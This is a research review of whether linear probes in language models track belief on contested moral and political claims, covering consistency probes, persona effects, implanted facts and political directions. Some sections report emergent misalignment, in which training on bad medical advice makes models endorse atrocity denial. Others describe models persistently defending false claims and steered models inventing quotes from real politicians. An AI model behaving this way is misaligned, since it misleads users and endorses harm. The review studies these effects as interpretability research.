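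The loss is also lower when the probe gives confident scores. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a definite answer even if the model is undecided, so a probe output near 1 doesn't mean that the model is nearly certain. Low scores for both answers, which might be appropriate if moral claims are neither true nor false, give an even higher loss than 0.5 and 0.5.

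Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Averaged over five of the models, leaving out one that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This suggests that CCS does more than reproduce the model's own answers. But all ten datasets have agreed answers, and Burns and colleagues limit the method to questions with "a well-defined answer".

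### Why many features besides truth pass the test

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

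For political questions, h could be "a typical Republican would answer yes". A probe that follows this property has a loss of 0, and so does one that follows a typical Democrat's answers, even though the two probes give opposite verdicts on many disputed questions. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe makes internet text easier to predict. They doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would have only a few features resembling truth, so that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own view.

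The theorem shows that such probes would score perfectly, but it does not show that training would find them or that a linear probe could express every property h. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice. They compared it with two simpler methods that also need no labels, one based on principal component analysis and one that sorts activations into two clusters.

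In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla received prompts about the sentiment of film reviews, each ending with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". All three methods fell to chance accuracy (50%) on sentiment. The two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

A more realistic version replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

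In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the text being tested. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and the others gave the correct one. These probes differed only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly gave correct answers.

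Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might not represent Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the final answer and Alice's opinion used the same word, "positive" or "negative". The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice, so her answer was arguably the best prediction of how the text would continue. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that CCS finds the most prominent feature than that it finds a character's beliefs. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers.

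This is a serious problem for disputed claims, since political side is likely to be a prominent feature of political text. Farquhar and colleagues could see that the probe was tracking Alice's opinion because they had labels for the film reviews. A researcher studying claims about abortion would have no agreed labels and would see only that the probe's answers were consistent.

A later algorithm, introduced by Wen, Ankner and colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, works without human labels. It did about as well as training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging which replies are helpful. Helpfulness is partly a matter of values, so that result is more relevant here than the one for maths. But the comparison still depends on having human labels that people accept as a standard.

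### Comparing harmful statements with safe ones

CCS checks the "Yes" and "No" answers to a single question, but a model with coherent beliefs should also treat opposite statements in opposite ways. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal measured this with a version of CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (AAAI 2026). They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

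Each pair gives four scores, because the researcher adds "Yes" and "No" to both statements. Call the scores s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s₊ should be close to h₋, and s₋ close to h₊. Sadiekh and colleagues measure this with

polar consistency = ½ [(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

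contradiction index = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋.

Polar consistency is close to 0 when the scores match as they should, and negative when one statement looks better with "Yes" added and the other looks better with "No" added. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first two rows of the table are simulated examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the third follows from the formulas.

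| Case | s₊ | s₋ | h₊ | h₋ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Scores everything 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that consistently accepts harmful stereotypes gets almost the same results on the two measures as one that consistently rejects them. This is reasonable for measures of coherence, but it means they can't show which side a model takes. To determine that, Sadiekh and colleagues use a separate accuracy score based on their own "safe" and "harmful" labels.

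In a longer version of the paper, Sadiekh and colleagues report that this accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the larger models' layers, but in only 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. In the larger models' layers that reached 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.41, closer to the 0.50 of a probe that scores everything equally than to the 0.17 of the ideal example. The probe's outputs were therefore less coherent than the accuracy alone suggests.

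A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which turns a negated statement into nonsense such as "Women are ttt inferior". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The two measures differed much less, by 0.03 and 0.07, between pairs that used "not" and a mixed set that also included rewordings. The probes therefore respond to how "not" changes a statement's meaning.

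However, this doesn't show that the probes detect beliefs. Adding or removing "not" can also change whether a statement is offensive, and a model can recognise an offensive statement without having a view on whether it is true. Several of the 16 models had extra training to detect hate speech or unsafe text. Among the smaller models, those with this training did better on the new measures, as expected if the probes partly detect harmfulness.

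The measures could still be useful for disputed claims, because calculating them doesn't require knowing which statement is right. A researcher could apply them to "Abortion is morally wrong" and "Abortion is not morally wrong". A high contradiction index would be a good reason not to attribute a belief to the model on the basis of that probe, though a low index would not be enough to justify attributing one.

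### Measuring positions by asking repeatedly

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) applied the coherence standard to questions without correct answers, although they examined what models say and not their activations. They tested whether models argue better for positions they already hold. They collected 300 subjective questions, including 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put these to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

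They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its prior position. They then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any of the four models changed its position. This left 145 of the 300. They also measured how much the answers varied when they asked the same question six times, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in category *k*. The categories were the two possible positions and a refusal to take either. If a model gives the same answer all six times, H is 0. If it gives a different answer once, H is 0.45, which was the highest value for GPT-4o on any question. The averages for the four models were between 0.011 and 0.021, so they nearly always repeated themselves.

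The models' positions may be less settled than these numbers make them look. The prompt told the models to take a clear stance and not to be neutral, so the method could not detect when a model had no view. Giving the same answer to identical wording is also a weaker test than giving it when the wording changes, and on more than half of the questions, at least one model failed the stronger test. Some of the remaining questions are easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go.

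Carro and colleagues then had the models debate these questions, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four models won more often when they defended their prior positions. This resembles a test of use, because a belief ought to affect how a model argues. But when a question was debated repeatedly, the judge favoured the same side about 85% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, a debater defending its own position would also be defending the judge's, and would win more often without arguing any better. When GPT-5 compared single arguments, it rated those against a model's prior position as clearer and more relevant. The judge's own opinion therefore plausibly explains at least part of the advantage.

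Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side and described the judge as someone who would disagree with the models' prior position. The models then often switched sides, which they rarely did without such a description. This is weak evidence that the models lacked beliefs, because they were told to persuade the judge, and a person who wanted to win might also argue for a side they didn't believe in.

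Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they had to give up accuracy as a standard, and they call their measure of belief "relatively weak". They met part of the coherence standard, since they tested rewording but not negation or logical combinations. They did not test uniformity, and the debates tested use only indirectly. The study shows that models can have stable stances on some subjective questions, which rebuts the view that their answers to such questions are arbitrary but leaves open whether a model represents those stances as true.

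Researchers could test for belief on contested questions using models whose activations are public. They could select questions on which a model's stance stays consistent when the question is reworded or negated, and check whether a probe trained on plain facts gives higher scores to the positions the model takes. They could then shift the model's activations along the probe's direction to see whether its practical advice changes. If both tests succeeded, the internal state the probe detects would meet a version of every standard for belief except accuracy on the disputed questions, which Herrmann and Levinstein do not require.

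## Whether a contested claim reads as true under one persona and false under another

Kozlowski and colleagues found that a truth probe trained on plain facts can give a disputed factual claim a high score when a model plays a liberal and a low score when it plays a conservative. A morality probe's output on disputed actions changed in the same way. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures instead, and concluded that the models mostly still represented the figures' mistaken beliefs as false. The two results conflict on whether a probe measures the belief of the role or of the model playing it, unless the experiments measured different things.

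### Two political personas and three classifiers

Kozlowski and colleagues set the persona with one line before the conversation, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They trained every classifier without a persona line and then left it unchanged, so a different score under a persona means that the model's activations changed.

Three kinds of truth classifier for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same uncontroversial Wikipedia statements. The first was a logistic probe on all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector. The second was a logistic probe on eight features selected from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The third scored each statement by comparing its activations with the model's activations for words such as "accurate",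 "verified" and "erroneous". Training set only the weight of each word, so this classifier had little room to fit accidental patterns in the statements. All the classifiers read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies.

For morality, they trained the same kinds of classifier on 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick versus lying about being sick to avoid a shift. They then tested these classifiers on 300 disputed actions covering 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. The 360 disputed factual claims covered 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic.

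In most political tests of probes, partisan vocabulary alone could explain the results. Comparing the same statement under two personas avoids this problem, because a classifier that used only the statement's words would give it the same score both times.

### Disputed factual claims

The truth classifiers were 94% to 99% accurate on the ordinary statements held back from training when the model had no persona. They stayed accurate under both personas, except that the autoencoder probe fell from 97% to 88% when the model played a conservative.

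The probabilities for the disputed claims changed much more. With no persona, the median probability of being true for claims that liberals would be expected to endorse was 86% with the logistic probe and 68% with the autoencoder probe. The liberal persona raised these figures to 98% and 75%. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three classifiers.

Claims that conservatives would be expected to endorse scored substantially higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one. The personas moved the two sets of claims in opposite directions, so a general shift in the probe's scores cannot explain the result. However, many of the conservative claims still read as untrue when the model played a conservative. Similarly, when asked "Is it true that…?", the model rarely denied that climate change is real, even in the conservative role.

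The high scores for liberal claims without a persona also match the model's default answers, which tend to affirm liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. This could be political bias, but some of the liberal claims may have better evidence behind them, as claims about climate change do. Without truth labels for the claims, the data cannot separate these explanations.

### Disputed actions

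The results for morality were clearer. For actions that conservatives would be expected to accept, the three classifiers gave median probabilities of "acceptable" between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. With no persona, the classifiers already rated nearly all the actions that liberals would be expected to accept as acceptable, so the liberal persona could hardly raise those scores. The conservative persona lowered them.

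One reason for the difference between morality and truth may be that facts don't constrain how a conservative persona judges an action. The persona can approve of owning a gun without contradicting anything the model has learned about the world, but denying climate change would contradict a great deal of what the model has learned.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the tests with the logistic and word-based classifiers on seven more models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. To judge significance, they swapped the persona labels on all of a topic's statements together, so that similar statements about one topic would not count as independent evidence. The only significant difference in the unexpected direction came from the logistic truth probe for Gemma 3 4B on conservative claims. In most models, the difference between personas was near zero in early layers and appeared about 40% to 50%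 of the way through the network.

### Whether the shift is in truth or in approval

The personas also changed which words the model associated with goodness. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on one axis from "liberal" to "conservative" and another from "good" to "bad". With no persona, a word's positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (r = 0.75), and under the conservative persona this association reversed (0.79).

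This allows another explanation of the truth results. If the truth direction partly overlaps with a direction for goodness, a liberal claim could score higher under the liberal persona because the model represents the claim as better, not as true. The word-based probe does not rule this out, because words such as "reliable" and "valid" express approval as well as truth. A useful test would be to remove the good–bad axis from the activations before applying the truth probe.

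The changed associations affect the model's behaviour. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis, such as soft–hard, and measured how its ratings of words shifted on another, such as good–bad. Under the conservative persona, the angles between that persona's own axes predicted these shifts with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the liberal persona's angles. Under the liberal persona, the correlation was 0.59 for its own angles and 0.44 for the conservative persona's. So the persona changes more than how a classifier scores the activations, although this experiment did not use the truth probes.

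A larger problem is that a probe that tracked only whether the persona agrees with a claim would give the same results. It would stay accurate on ordinary facts, which both personas accept, and would score each side's disputed claims higher under the matching persona. Distinguishing agreement from truth requires testing the probe on false claims that the persona believes.

### False claims that a historical figure would have believed

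Sturgeon and colleagues built such a set for 15 personas, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The claims Darwin would have rejected include errors already corrected by 1882. All the claims are false, so higher scores for the accepted ones would suggest that the scores track the persona's agreement rather than truth.

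The truth probe came from 800 true and 800 false statements in Marks and Tegmark's data. It read the last token of each claim, which Sturgeon and colleagues placed in the user's message. They measured the effect of a persona as

gap = (change in score for accepted claims) − (change in score for rejected claims).

In Llama 3.3 70B, a detailed persona prompt produced a gap of +0.86 between accepted and rejected claims at layer 56 of 80, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. Persona prompts lowered the scores of both groups, but lowered the accepted claims' scores less. Sturgeon and colleagues call this "protection" and describe the shift as small because the accepted claims stayed close to the rejected ones and did not move into the region of true statements.

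The shift may be larger at some other layers. The table combines their average scores without a persona and the changes they report at layer 30, assuming both come from that layer.

| Kind of claim | No persona | With persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the persona's time | 0.41 | −1.20 |
| False, and accepted by the persona | −1.10 | −2.01 |
| False, and rejected by the persona | −0.97 | −2.85 |

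Without a persona, the false claims that the persona accepts score about the same as those it rejects. With the persona, the accepted false claims score halfway between the rejected ones and the true claims. But these scores come from layer 30, which is a weak basis for any conclusion, because at layers 24 to 30 the Llama probe distinguished even ordinary true statements from false ones no better than chance in chat format. At layer 56, its AUROC on such statements was 0.92.

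In Llama, part of the gap comes from having a conversation about facts or historical people in the prompt, even without the matching persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues described the persona only through 32 biographical questions and answers, the gap at layer 30 was +0.88. Biographical facts about other people gave +0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia facts gave +0.33 to +0.36. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

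### Endorsement and truth as separate directions

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to tell accepted false claims from rejected ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). They conclude that what a persona would endorse is a different property from truth.

The result is useful evidence that the truth probe is not just detecting old-fashioned beliefs. It is weaker evidence on whether a truth probe tracks what a model itself endorses. The new probe separates superseded theories, such as the luminiferous aether, from errors that people at the time would have recognised, and a model could represent that distinction as historical knowledge without agreeing with any of the claims. Lu's endorsement direction instead came from a model's judgements of its own answers. Ordinary cosine similarity is also an imperfect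 measure of whether two probes' scores agree.

### Training that changes more than the role

Prompts leave a model's weights as they were, but training does not. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of training, and rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1:

calibrated score = (score − mean for false) / (mean for true − mean for false).

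Role-play fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona raised Llama 3.3 70B's score for false claims accepted at the time by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims accepted at the time. The false claims therefore scored about 0.38 before training, probably because many superseded theories sound plausible.

A more thorough method, Open Character Training, first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. Its reported shift was +0.124. Elsewhere, Sturgeon and colleagues report +0.124 as the gap between accepted and rejected claims at layer 30, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the +0.05.

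The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. Scores for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the perpetrators rose by 0.28 on average, although the training data was medical.

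The effect differed by subject. The table shows how far false statements moved towards the true region in each model, for six of the 13 categories.

| Category of false statement | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praise for people who committed atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
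| Approval of violence | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Contempt for kindness | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Simple factual errors | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Several of these categories consist largely of value claims, where "false" means that the statement takes the harmful side, as in "Helping a stranger in distress is a foolish risk that invites exploitation." These claims moved less along the truth direction, and less consistently across models, than denials of well-documented events. Training that makes a model more willing to endorse harm therefore doesn't raise all harmful claims equally.

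Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was 0.58 in Llama, compared with about 0.97 for role-play fine-tuning, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered model. The shift does not depend on retraining the probe, because the original probe gave a larger shift for atrocity denial (+0.48, compared with +0.29 for the new probe).

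Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the models would stand by these claims by presenting a false claim as the model's own statement and replying that many experts disagree. Llama defended 14% of the claims its persona would have accepted after role-play fine-tuning and 62% after character training, while the misaligned model defended 56% of its false claims. Probe scores partly predicted this behaviour in the role-play models, which defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. But the misaligned models also defended simple factual errors at high rates, even though the probe scores of those errors barely changed, so much of their resistance may be a general tendency to stand by whatever they have said.

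### Facts implanted by a prompt or by training

Prompts that assert a fact can have a much larger effect on a truth probe than the historical personas did. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same Llama 3.3 70B to treat 24 false claims as true, ranging from plausible news events to "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". Their methods included a persuasive system prompt and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that presented a claim as true, such as articles and textbooks from a world where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F.

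A logistic probe at layer 35 was trained on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. For most of the implanted claims, both methods made the probe classify the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the most obviously false claims.

Slocum and colleagues challenged the model by telling it to answer from common sense and first principles, or by having another model argue with it over four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had been given in prompts but mostly kept those it had been trained on. A truth probe can therefore give the same result for a claim that a model holds only for the current conversation and one that it will defend. Kozlowski and colleagues did not challenge their political personas, so the shifts they found could disappear under challenge as easily as the prompted claims did.

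Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that could reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new probes with the correct labels, testing each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes identified most of the false claims, including many that the model had learned from documents. They failed on the most plausible ones, namely all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

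A probe's ability to pick out a claim doesn't mean that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could use this difference. The study tested only factual claims and left value claims to later work, so it remains unclear whether training on documents about the ethics of abortion would shift a truth probe's output in the same way.

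### Roles that change during a conversation

A model can also take on a role gradually. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B and tracked how a probe scored "Yes" and "No" answers to various questions. Some of the probe's training prompts said that it was "opposite day", but their labels were still based on the facts, so that the probe would not simply follow whichever answer the model was expected to give.

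In one script, the model gradually comes to claim that chakras give it spiritual power and that it is a god. By the end, the probe ranked wrong answers about chakras above correct ones, while its scores for basic science hardly changed. The model's own accuracy also fell from 78% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

In another script, two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a disputed question, whether language models are conscious. The probe's classification switched back and forth as the model processed each side's turns. Science fiction stories, even one about a conscious language model, had much weaker effects, which suggests that the role matters more than the topic. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows or believes.

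### Do the political and historical results conflict?

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Claims | Where the probe reads | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Current political disputes | Last token before the reply | Many verdicts reverse |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Superseded or long-rejected beliefs | End of the claim, in the user's message | Accepted claims fall less than rejected ones |
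| Slocum and colleagues | Invented facts of varying plausibility | End of a proposed answer | Most verdicts reverse, except on obvious falsehoods |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Questions about the conversation's subject | The word "Yes" or "No" in a reply | Verdicts reverse on that subject |

The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference. Training data contains confident statements on both sides of the argument about voter fraud, so a persona can draw on either, but modern texts rarely assert that the luminiferous aether exists. Kozlowski and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the readings for ordinary facts hardly changed between roles and denials of climate change tended to read as untrue in both. So does the finding that Slocum and colleagues' prompts had little effect on obvious falsehoods. The chakra conversation fits less well, because it reversed answers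 the model had mostly got right.

Token position may explain some of the rest. Kozlowski and colleagues measured activations just before the model answers, where they report that persona effects are largest. When they averaged activations over the whole prompt instead, the differences between the two personas' word axes were about half as large, though the pattern was nearly the same. A probe placed just before the answer may also pick up the answer the model is about to give, which would make what it measures closer to endorsement. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved their claims from the user's message to the model's own reply.

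The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' better Llama reading was taken 70% of the way through the network, where political personas also have strong effects.

The two papers also report their results on different scales. Kozlowski and colleagues give probabilities, which respond most to changes in a probe's raw score near 50%. Adding 2 to the raw score moves one claim from 27% to 73%, but another from 98% to only 99.7%. Disputed claims often start near the middle, where a moderate shift reverses the verdict. Sturgeon and colleagues' +0.05 is a twentieth of the distance between the average false statement and the average true one, and it measures the effect of fine-tuning, not of a prompt. Comparing it directly with a fall from 86% to below 50% exaggerates the difference between the two studies' results.

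The results therefore don't contradict each other. The strength of the persona can't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues described each character in detail yet found a smaller effect than Kozlowski and colleagues got from one sentence. To find out how much the claims themselves matter, researchers could test one model on both political and historical claims under both kinds of persona, using the same probe at the same positions.

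### Whose belief does a probe read?

A model's activations can represent more than one point of view at once. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B could decode both the beliefs of a story's protagonist and those of an all-knowing observer, though the observer's were easier to decode. Researchers can distinguish the two sets of beliefs only by using stories in which the protagonist is mistaken.

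Standard truth probes are trained on plain facts. The default assistant, a liberal persona and a conservative persona all agree about these, so the training labels can't determine whose belief a probe learns to read.

Leaving out the persona prompt doesn't produce a neutral reading either, because a chat model with no instructions still plays the helpful assistant it was trained to be in post-training. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for underlying preferences that stay the same across a model's personas and found no clear sign of any. The 86% that liberal claims received without a persona prompt is therefore better understood as a reading of the assistant persona than of a model with no persona.

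Gilg and colleagues also show that a probe can separate true from false statements without consistently tracking truth. They trained a probe to predict which tasks a model would choose, using no truth labels, and it still separated true from false statements. When they told Gemma 3 27B that it was a compulsive liar, the probe's ranking reversed. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe's ranking of political opinions reversed between Democrat and Republican prompts. In Gemma, the probe separated these opinions strongly under the Democrat prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one.

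Some of these reversals under a persona may reflect how well a statement fits the surrounding text. As a control in the same study, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a text encoder, a model that represents the content of a text but does not play a role in the conversation. This probe's ranking of true and false statements also reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie, although it did not reproduce Gemma's reversal on harmful tasks under an evil persona. Kozlowski and colleagues did not run this control, and a text encoder might also represent a claim about voter fraud as fitting the words "conservative Republican".

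Training probes on several personas might make their readings more stable. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that directions derived from contrasting personas helped probes for deception and sycophancy transfer between datasets, but they did not test political claims. Testing a probe on ordinary facts under each persona would not be enough to show that its readings of disputed claims are stable. Kozlowski and colleagues' logistic probe passed that test under both personas, but its classifications of disputed claims depended on which persona the model was playing.

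## Whether political stance is encoded apart from truth

A truth probe's score for a disputed claim changes with the political role a model plays, so the probe may be reading politics as well as truth. Several teams have found directions in models' activations that separate left-leaning from right-leaning text. A claim's political side should affect its truth score only if a political direction overlaps with the truth direction. In that case, the probe will give one party's claims higher scores even where the evidence is evenly balanced.

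### How researchers find a political direction

The method is the same as for a truth probe, with political labels instead of true and false. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three chat models with 7 billion parameters to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. The label for each prompt was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Since the label is a number, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression. For each attention head, they found the weights θ that minimise

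L = Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where *x* is the head's output, *y* is the politician's score and the second term penalises large weights.

Each probe's score was the Spearman correlation between its ranking of politicians left out of training and their real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The best head in each model scored about 0.85, and most of the high-scoring heads were in the middle layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.15.

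These prompts contained little except a name, so the models might simply have memorised the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes to prompts asking for statements from 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with the outlets' slant as rated by Ad Fontes Media, a company that uses politically balanced panels. The probes thus learned something more general than voting scores, though a model could encode Fox News's conservative reputation without representing any particular argument as conservative.

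Other teams have used political text instead of names. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best head reached 90% accuracy. It was in layer 30 of 32, much later than the best heads in two of Kim and colleagues' three models. Heads in layers 11 and 13 also exceeded 80%, so earlier layers carry the signal too.

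*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used the chat version of the same model and 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled by the author's party. Tam trained logistic probes to predict party from the full activation vector rather than from single heads. Their AUROC rose from near chance in the first layers to 0.92 at layer 14, and changed little after that. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Part of the gap comes from comparing AUROC with accuracy, and many tweets have no political content, but the activations probably contain more partisan information than the model's answers reveal.

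Tam did not compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the tweets' words, so it is unclear how much of this goes beyond vocabulary. The probe's poor results in the first layers don't rule out reliance on vocabulary, because the last token's vector contains little information from the rest of the tweet at those layers. At layer 18, a difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of only 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the logistic direction. The logistic probe may do better because it cancels out other features, such as topic, that differ between the parties' tweets.

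### One political axis or several

*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits politics into four dimensions. With a single left–right axis, researchers would have to assume that a person's views on taxes go with their views on policing.

| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Example topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | taxes, jobs, banking |
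| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | liberty | authority | guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education, culture |

In one study, GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each of 970 news headlines. Linear probes on eight models classified held-out statements with average accuracies of 92% to 96%.

The directions overlapped unexpectedly in early layers. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. These directions come from principal component analysis, which classified statements less accurately than the linear probes did, so the method may have produced part of the early overlap. On statements from other sources, the separate probes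 stayed accurate, while a single left–right probe became less accurate.

A truth direction might overlap with the economic dimension but not the civil one. A probe trained on congressional tweets would mix the two dimensions, because American parties take sides on both.

### What steering changes

Kim and colleagues steered up to 96 attention heads in each model, shifting each head's output in proportion to how much it normally varies. The models then wrote short essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated their slant. Its ratings closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. Steering the later layers had almost no effect.

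Gurgurov and colleagues tested steering with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. Directions learned from English text shifted the model's answers in English and four other languages, but steering sometimes made many replies unusable. In Turkish, pushing the model towards liberal answers at medium strength raised the number of unusable replies from about 1 to 33, so a shift measured on the remaining answers is weak evidence about the model's views.

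Steering can also change the factual claims a model makes. After the words "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", Tam's leftward steering produced text citing an Economic Policy Institute study that showed gains for 41 million workers, while rightward steering produced text citing a study by the libertarian Cato Institute that showed a cost of $1,200 per family. In other outputs, the steered model attributed invented statements to real politicians. Some outputs went against the intended direction. When the topic was enlarging the Supreme Court, leftward steering produced a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, that enlargement was a "grave threat" to democracy.

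These changes resemble what Lu and colleagues saw when they steered a model along the valence-assent axis and the model's figure for passport ownership changed. But the minimum wage example does not show that the political direction changes what the model represents as true. The model may just be imitating a different kind of source, as it would if asked for a Cato press release. Applying a truth probe to the invented claims at a layer after the steering could help distinguish these possibilities.

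### Whose politics the direction encodes

A political direction could encode whose view a text expresses, what the audience wants to hear or the model's own political preference. The first is the safest interpretation of most of these studies. Kim and colleagues' labels describe the speaker, and Tam's describe the person who wrote each tweet. A model could represent both without having any political preference.

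Tam instead describes the direction as part of the model's representation of its user. The experiments do not test this, because they never vary the user's politics while holding the text constant. A model might treat a tweet's author as its user, but it would also need to recognise partisan language to summarise a newspaper. Models may also adapt their answers to a user's politics without this direction being the cause.

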